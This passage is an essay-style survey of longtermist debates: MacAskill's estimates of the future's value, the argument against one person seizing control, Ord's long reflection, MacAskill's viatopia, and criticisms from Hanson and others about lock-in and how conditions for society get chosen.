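MacAskill used to think the future, if humanity survived, would on average have less than 1 percent of its possible value. He now says 5 to 10 percent, largely because of arguments like those about trade. This is roughly the factor of ten that Christiano guessed. Someone who trusts her own values might be tempted by such an estimate to take over and do better.

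If there is a correct moral view, the narrow target is a reason for her not to take over. Suppose she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that her view is correct in every important detail, and that a world built on a mistaken view would be worth almost nothing. Even if she were certain to succeed, taking over would have an expected value of about 2 percent of the best future, compared with 5 to 10 percent for leaving things to society.

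Someone has a stronger case for taking control if people's values would never converge and she judges the future only by her own. Forethought imagines a person who has a billionth of the world's power and could multiply it a hundredfold over her lifetime. By her standards, this might raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. But if people's values do tend to converge, and the future is on course for 10 percent of its possible value, she could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point. Forethought thinks someone who devoted her life to this could probably raise it by more, so it recommends acting as if values converge. An anti-realist who is confident that values don't converge has little reason to accept this advice.

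### The long reflection and viatopia

Several philosophers would rather improve the society that makes the decisions than take the decisions away from it. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which Hanson (2021) quotes in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, divides humanity's future into three phases. People should first reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or anything else that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential) and keep it low. They should then hold a "long reflection" on what they really want, and only afterwards try to achieve it. Before any bold and possibly irreversible step, they should be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming at. Ord suspects that a minimal set of binding international rules would be safer than a single world state.

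Similarly, MacAskill proposes that once the risk of extinction is close to zero, people should build a society that reflects and keeps its options open as much as possible. Suggested lengths for this period range from centuries to millions of years. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Quotes about the long reflection*, leaves open whether a long reflection would be justified and how anyone could carry it out.

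MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future. People can aim for it without knowing what that future would be, just as adventurers lost in the wilderness can see that climbing to higher ground would help. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Protopianism is close to what Sen recommends, but MacAskill thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

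His list of conditions, which he calls provisional, begins with things that would be useful to a society whatever its aims. These are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low risks of catastrophe. To steer well, the society should also:

- keep a wide variety of futures possible;
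- help people to reflect on their values, and encourage them to want to;
- organise collective debate so that better arguments win in the long run;
- make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value;
- be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would need a far more powerful government than its supporters realise. A treaty against nuclear war only has to stop a few kinds of action, but most irreversible change comes from huge numbers of small choices that push in the same direction, as when millions of people bought cars and cities grew to suit them. A government would have to control much of ordinary life to prevent such change for centuries.

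Hanson also thinks the reflection would change the values it was supposed to examine. People who grew up in a world devoted to discussion might come to see a world without other change as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Suppose ten groups must all agree to end it, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing in each generation. The chance that all ten agree in a given generation is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the reflection would last around nine generations on average. If one group permanently refused, the reflection would never end, and a plan meant to avoid lock-in would have caused it.

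Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would want to stop. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes a related problem with putting safety first. To eliminate nearly all existential risk, people would probably have to make some of the irreversible decisions they were supposed to postpone, including decisions about global government, space settlement and enhancing human minds.

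Bentham's Bulldog defends a more modest proposal in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026). On this account, Ord didn't mean that everyone should freeze progress for a thousand years, and AI systems may soon do a thousand years' worth of thinking in a few years. If people had settled the galaxy a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, so it seems reasonable to think carefully before settling it now. The proposal answers part of Hanson's criticism, since he accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A ten-year ban on claiming other star systems would be much less intrusive than a ban on every change that is hard to reverse. But if AI systems do most of the thinking, people need grounds for trusting them, as they would for a handover.

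One of the blogger's readers objected that people who reason for a long time without trying anything tend to go badly wrong. If each step of an argument has a 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that twenty steps are all sound is 36 percent. The reader would let people reflect while they expand into space. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* also warns that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. These are good reasons to let people try things they can undo, such as a small colony with unusual laws, but weaker reasons to let someone settle an entire galaxy, which would be hard to undo.

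Viatopia doesn't require a freeze, so Hanson's argument has less force against it. But keeping many futures possible means stopping people from closing them off, and somebody must have the power to do that. Requiring stability adds to the danger, because arrangements that are hard to overturn are also hard to correct if they turn out to be bad.

### Choosing the conditions

Even if people could create these conditions without an oppressive government, choosing the conditions would take ethical judgment, as one of Soares's readers pointed out. Even material abundance is contested, because on some religious and conservative views it would go on destroying traditional ways of life. Some environmentalists wouldn't want society to keep open the option of settling other stars, because they would regard such settlement as a catastrophe. And to arrange for better arguments to win, people would need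 some idea of what makes an argument better.

The people choosing society's future may not choose well. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. If that is right, whoever designed viatopia would probably be too confident in the design.

Still, choosing the conditions doesn't require a complete ethical theory. A believer and an atheist who disagree about the best society can both see that avoiding nuclear war makes their own version more likely. As with Dominance, it is enough for a condition to help on every view they take seriously. Avoiding war and letting people publish their objections both come close to passing this test, but material abundance does less well. Even a condition that passes might be illegitimate to impose. MacAskill says he doesn't discuss whether a great future also has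 to come about through a just process, and Estlund would want that settled before anyone sets the conditions for everybody else.

The conditions can also conflict, which forces a choice between them. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that a procedure for giving people what they want can produce very different results from one that combines their best guesses about what is right. Suppose 70 percent of citizens want cheap protein from farmed insects, but 60 percent believe, on honest reflection, that farming insects is wrong. Whoever writes the ballot question would then decide the outcome, because a majority would allow the farms if asked what they want and reject them if asked what they think is right.
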